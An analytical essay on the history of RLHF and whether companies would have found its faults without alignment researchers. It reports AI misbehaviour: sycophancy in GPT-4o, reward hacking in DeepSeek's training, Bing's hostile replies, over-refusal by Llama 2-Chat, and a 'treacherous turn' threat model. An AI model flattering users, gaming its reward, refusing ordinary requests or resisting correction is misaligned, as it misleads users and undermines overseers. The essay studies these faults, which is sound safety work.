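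DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, describes how that came about in *What just happened?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who led Sparrow, had earlier started OpenAI's team for fine-tuning language models. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, expected the project to fail because reinforcement learning alone seemed too easy. He later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

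The three labs known to have had a pipeline before ChatGPT all got it from one small circle of alignment researchers, which fits Habryka's argument quite well. Ngo uses this to object to how people at these labs justified their work. They said that someone else would do it if they didn't, but Ngo argues that the most likely "someone else" was another alignment researcher with the same excuse.

Christiano thought that even without him, John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, so his team was hardly an example of work done independently of safety concerns.

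They also disagreed about how much RLHF improved the product. Christiano said he had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. He thought it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users, had made it much easier to try, and had released it to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

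Ngo objects that OpenAI's contractors preferred a small InstructGPT to a model more than 100 times larger, which Ngo takes to have had supervised fine-tuning. But the larger model in that headline result was the original GPT-3, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF rather than imitation. The 2020 summarisation project supports Ngo's side better, because a model trained on comparisons beat a much larger one trained by imitation, though a result about Reddit summaries might not hold for conversation.

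The cruder alternative, imitating the outputs that people rate highest, also depended on human preferences. It is rejection sampling with people in place of the reward model. If people slightly prefer flattery, a company using this method will train its model to flatter, even without running PPO. So even if Christiano is right and nobody needed RLHF, companies would have met many of the same faults.

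In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, gave users hostile and erratic replies. Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one, relying on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had used only supervised training. Another commenter on Christiano's post thought Microsoft had just trained Bing badly. Bing repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of those models had been through RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that Bing would still fail much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised data alone.

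Other readers noted that Bing's web search complicated the comparison, because users deliberately planted pages for it to find, which no benchmark had tested. One reader guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's best responses but more to prevent its worst ones. That would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, but it might not show up in the side-by-side comparisons Christiano had seen.

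Bing is weak evidence about RLHF, since the argument depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained it. It is better evidence about demand, because the public quickly found its hostile replies, whatever their cause, and Microsoft had strong reasons to stop them.

By the end, Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment in AI by 2–5%, and estimated that not releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was one part of it.

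### Adoption, discovery and timing

Christiano and Habryka mostly argued about whether others would have adopted the method. Whether adopters would have found its faults, and when, are separate questions. A company can use a method for years without noticing what it does wrong, and it may discover a fault only after the damage is done.

Meta and the Chinese labs adopted RLHF after ChatGPT had shown that it was commercially worthwhile, so their adoption is very weak evidence about whether companies would have used it without OpenAI's alignment team. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone is 60% confident that companies would soon have developed RLHF by themselves. If they would have, the chance of Meta using it by 2023 was 98%. If they would not have, the chance was still 90%, because Meta could copy a proven success. Seeing Meta use it should then raise the person's confidence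 from 60% to only 62%.

Evidence from before ChatGPT would count for more. Suppose Meta had a 30% chance of having a pipeline by late 2022 if companies were on course to develop one, and a 5% chance if they weren't. Finding such a pipeline would have raised the probability that they were on course from 60% to 90%. Finding none lowers it to just over 52%, which is weak evidence against Christiano's view. He could fairly reply that even the 30% is too high, since he expected companies to develop RLHF only when it began to matter commercially.

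By their own account, many of Meta's researchers at first preferred supervised examples and changed their minds after working with comparisons. Hassabis was sceptical too, until the Sparrow team showed him a result. Both cases suggest that companies doubted the method until they saw it work, then accepted it quickly. Natasha Jaques, Florian Böhm and their colleagues were also developing parts of it outside OpenAI by 2019. Without the alignment researchers, RLHF would very likely still have arrived, but probably later, perhaps by a few years.

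### From demand to discovery

The argument that the market would also have exposed the faults has four steps:

1. Demand for good chatbots makes companies optimise hard for people's approval.
2. Hard optimisation exposes the faults of the method.
3. Exposed faults cost the company money.
4. Companies study the faults that cost them money.

The record supports the premise that there was commercial demand for preference fine-tuning. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 alone, and later tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. But DeepSeek confined its preference rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's training because it had seen reward hacking, and several Chinese labs moved much of their training to tasks with checkable answers. A company that cuts back on preference training after finding one fault has less occasion to find the others.

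The weak point in the argument is the claim that hard optimisation exposes faults. Such optimisation makes faults worse, but not always easier to see. Training raises the reward model's score. If people's ratings fall as the score rises, any company that asks people to compare the old version with the new one will find out. But if their ratings rise too, while the responses serve users less well, the same comparison will favour releasing the new version.

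Over-optimising against a reward model mostly produces answers that score higher than human ratings justify, so Meta could guard against reward hacking with a second reward model and human raters. Sycophantic answers can get high ratings from users while working against their interests, which is why OpenAI's user trials failed to stop the sycophantic GPT-4o. More optimisation would eventually expose sycophancy too, as it did with GPT-4o, but only by making it extreme.

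Even an exposed fault may do the company no commercial harm unless somebody notices the damage and blames the product. When Llama 2-Chat refused to help with a game of checkers, the user knew at once what had gone wrong and which company to complain about. A user who gets a convincing wrong answer may act on it and never learn why things turned out badly. People in Myra Cheng's experiments trusted the flattering responses more, and trust is roughly what a company wants from its customers. A two-week trial will favour flattery if it makes people use a chatbot 1% more during the trial, even if they use it 2% less over the following year.

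One reader of *What just happened?* took the opposite view, that a company that can't align a model can't deploy it. Lawsuits, arrests or regulators will stop a product that is too destructive. This seems right about flagrant failures such as Bing's, but it is less convincing about faults that pass every check before launch and then please customers. In China, some of the pressure to align models also comes from the regulator.

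Companies certainly fix faults that cost them money, but they can do so by treating the symptom, without studying the cause. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could largely suppress an exploit with 20 to 100 examples, and Moonshot AI wrote a rule against opening with praise. Meta restored its model's ability to rhyme without establishing why it had been lost. Another developer could not learn from any of these repairs when to expect the problem.

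Some commercial teams did study faults in more depth. Abacus.AI proved that DPO's loss lets the chosen responses become less likely, and DeepSeek published a chart of reward hacking in its own training. Each fault was blocking something the company was trying to do, such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs. Commercial developers seem to study a fault properly when it keeps them from reaching a target they can measure.

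### What ordinary checks would catch

Faults therefore differ in how they affect ratings and how they affect the product. The last column is a judgement about a company with competent engineers, paying customers and no theory of AI risk.

| Fault | Effect on ratings | Effect on the product | Would ordinary checks find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken JSON or a forgotten name | Little or none | Fails at once | Yes, in the first weeks of use |
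| False refusals | Lower for a few prompts, with almost no change in the average | Annoys users at once | Yes, through staff and complaints |
| Falling likelihood of chosen responses under DPO | Depends on the task | More mistakes in mathematics | Yes, from training curves |
| Over-optimisation | The model's score rises and people's ratings fall | Worse responses | Yes, if people also judge the later versions |
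| Length bias | Often higher | Higher running costs and tedious answers | Probably, through the bills |
| Lost variety | None for any single response | Hurts the few uses that need variety | Perhaps, if one of those customers looks |
| Sycophancy | Higher | Slow harm to users, and a scandal if extreme | Only when extreme |
| Convincing wrong answers | Higher | Harm that users may not trace to the product | Probably not |

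Ratings alone are a poor guide to quality. If a model produced broken JSON, customers' software would have failed on it the same day, however highly raters had scored the answer. Real-world use quickly exposes faults in anything that has to work with other software, but it does little to show whether an answer was honest.

People often like longer answers, so their ratings don't reveal length bias, but every extra token costs the company money.

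On this sorting, commercial demand would have been enough for at least half the faults on the list. It tends to miss cases where the judge and the model are both wrong. Alignment researchers had a particular reason to worry about these cases because they expected future systems to do work that people cannot check.

The sorting also bears on a proposal that safety researchers could leave RLHF to companies, which will work out how to make it run if their products need it, and study the problems it won't solve. The bottom rows of the table describe those problems fairly well. One objection is that product teams may not try the variants that matter most for safety, such as driving the failure rate far below what customers would demand. Another is that someone has to train a model on human feedback before anyone can measure how it flatters people, and before ChatGPT almost nobody outside the alignment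 teams was doing so.

Christiano has some sympathy for a version of this proposal. He is most persuaded by the criticism that the methods meant to follow RLHF did not work well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the meantime on something that worked at a smaller scale.

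### In time for what?

DPO gives the clearest measure of how fast developers find faults without help. Stanford researchers published the method in May 2023, and Abacus.AI reported its main fault nine months later, in February 2024. By then, several commercial labs were using DPO. That is probably fast enough for a chatbot, since a company can retrain or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days.

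Companies find faults in their products through trial and error, which works when they can survive the same fault many times. But Christiano's background worry was a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop people from correcting it. He warned that such a system could cause trouble too quickly for anyone to detect or correct it. A company might then have no chance to learn from customers' complaints and release a better version.

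For less dramatic faults, one can at least compare dates. Ethan Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy in December 2022, 28 months before the GPT-4o scandal. If the scandal shows when demand would have forced companies to pay attention, alignment research gave them a head start of more than two years. That is much longer than 16 weeks, Habryka's higher estimate of how far ChatGPT brought the timetable forward. But one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other, because the head start applies to one fault, while faster progress leaves less time for every unsolved problem.

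The head start also matters only if people use it. A reader of *What just happened?*, writing as Raemon, argued that they mostly don't need to. Companies naturally work on "legible" problems, which are easy to see and explain, once those problems appear in a product. On this view, solving them early gains little because there would have been just as much time to fix them later. Raemon argued that safety researchers should spend the years beforehand on problems that are harder to explain and have no commercial use.

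Another reader replied that Raemon had treated two different thresholds as one. A problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it without being obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution. If development continues, the time left depends on when dangerous systems arrive, so starting early does help. The reader accepted the weaker claim that extra work on visible problems does less good than people expect because others will join in later.

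The GPT-4o case raises difficulties for both of them. OpenAI's own staff could see the problem before the launch, but the company didn't act until the scandal.

### What companies keep to themselves

This evidence comes from reports published by Meta, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Ai2 and Hugging Face, which are unusual in that they all released model weights. A developer that gives away its model has less to lose by describing how it was made. Companies that sell access to closed models have published much less about training since 2022. Meta also stopped publishing such details when it stopped treating openness as its main selling point.

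Sam Marks leads a team at Anthropic on supervising AI systems whose work is hard to check. In a comment on Ngo's post, he explained why he now publishes less than he used to. Some of the work is routine, and publishing some of it would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some would also make models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who worry about helping competitors. A product team has even less reason than a safety researcher like Marks to tell rivals about a fault it has fixed, because it has an advantage for as long as their models still have the fault.

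Companies can therefore know a good deal about faults that they have never published. If five companies each discover the same fault, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it, there is a 59% chance that none of them does. An academic who then reports the fault two years later will look like its discoverer. For this reason, the table of first reports, in which alignment researchers came first for six faults out of seven, surely overstates their lead, though nobody can say by how much.

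Products are also an incomplete record. Ngo credits Anthropic with holding back its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT appeared, so a count of chatbots on the market in November 2022 would have missed it. Papers can also appear long after the discoveries they report. A reader of the same post pointed out that OpenAI held back its 2020 paper on scaling laws for about six months.

The reports are also biased in the other direction, because companies like to report faults that they have fixed and may leave out those they noticed but failed to fix. Meta and Zhipu, for example, both reported success against forgetting without giving a measurement. So the reports probably make commercial developers look less aware of faults than they were, and better at fixing them.

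The failure to report sycophancy is the hardest omission to explain. Meta and Zhipu may have missed it, or may have seen it and not reported it. Both companies published other embarrassing faults, including a model that mistook a dessert for a sex act, so ignorance or lack of interest seems more likely than concealment. This reasoning applies only to developers that were otherwise frank, not to Google or any other company that kept its training private.

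### Whether the research helped safety

One argument that commercial demand would have been enough is that developers needed little theory to find the faults. Meta's staff found false refusals by chatting, Zhipu found forgetting in its own product, and a company selling AI tools found the fault in DPO. If one of them had invented RLHF, it would have been credited with most of the early discoveries. Marks defends safety work but accepts that companies can often move researchers with no special interest in safety to alignment work that improves products. One of the researchers behind *Safetywashing* added that scores on about half the safety benchmarks they tested rose closely with general ability, including scores for preference alignment. Ordinary competition would raise such scores anyway.

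The argument that commercial demand would not have been enough rests on fewer discoveries, but ones that were harder to make. Alignment researchers predicted that optimizing a policy too far against a learned reward would make it worse, and they measured the decline in 2020, before there was a product for users to complain about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is usually scathing about AI labs, praised that work because the team had imagined what might go wrong before seeing it happen, and then measured how much it did. Alignment researchers also tested for sycophancy while users still enjoyed it. Nothing in the published record shows a commercial team doing the same without borrowing from alignment researchers.

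That second list makes it doubtful that commercial demand alone would have been enough, but it doesn't settle whether the research made AI safer overall. Ngo thinks the benefits were small and the downsides large. Researchers had justified RLHF as the first step towards better ways of supervising AI, but Ngo thinks the next step more or less never came. Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI systems. Ngo adds that the early RLHF papers look very much like what someone would have produced if they were trying to build the most capable AI.

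Marks defended the order of Christiano's work, arguing that if researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, they could not have told whether a good result came from the debate or from the human labels it used. Marks also asked Ngo for a more careful account of the benefits. Ngo declined, saying that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He proposed treating arguments that depend on such guesses as rationalisations unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity. Another reader replied that people have no good alternative to reasoning about what might have happened. Ngo's rule, if it is sound, applies equally to anyone confident that the market would have found everything.

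When a reader brought up Yudkowsky's praise, Ngo conceded that the work may have been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. A commenter on the other side who had studied over-optimisation at OpenAI, apparently Leo Gao, also conceded that he no longer believes this work helps with alignment in the way he once hoped, though he is confident that it did not advance capabilities.
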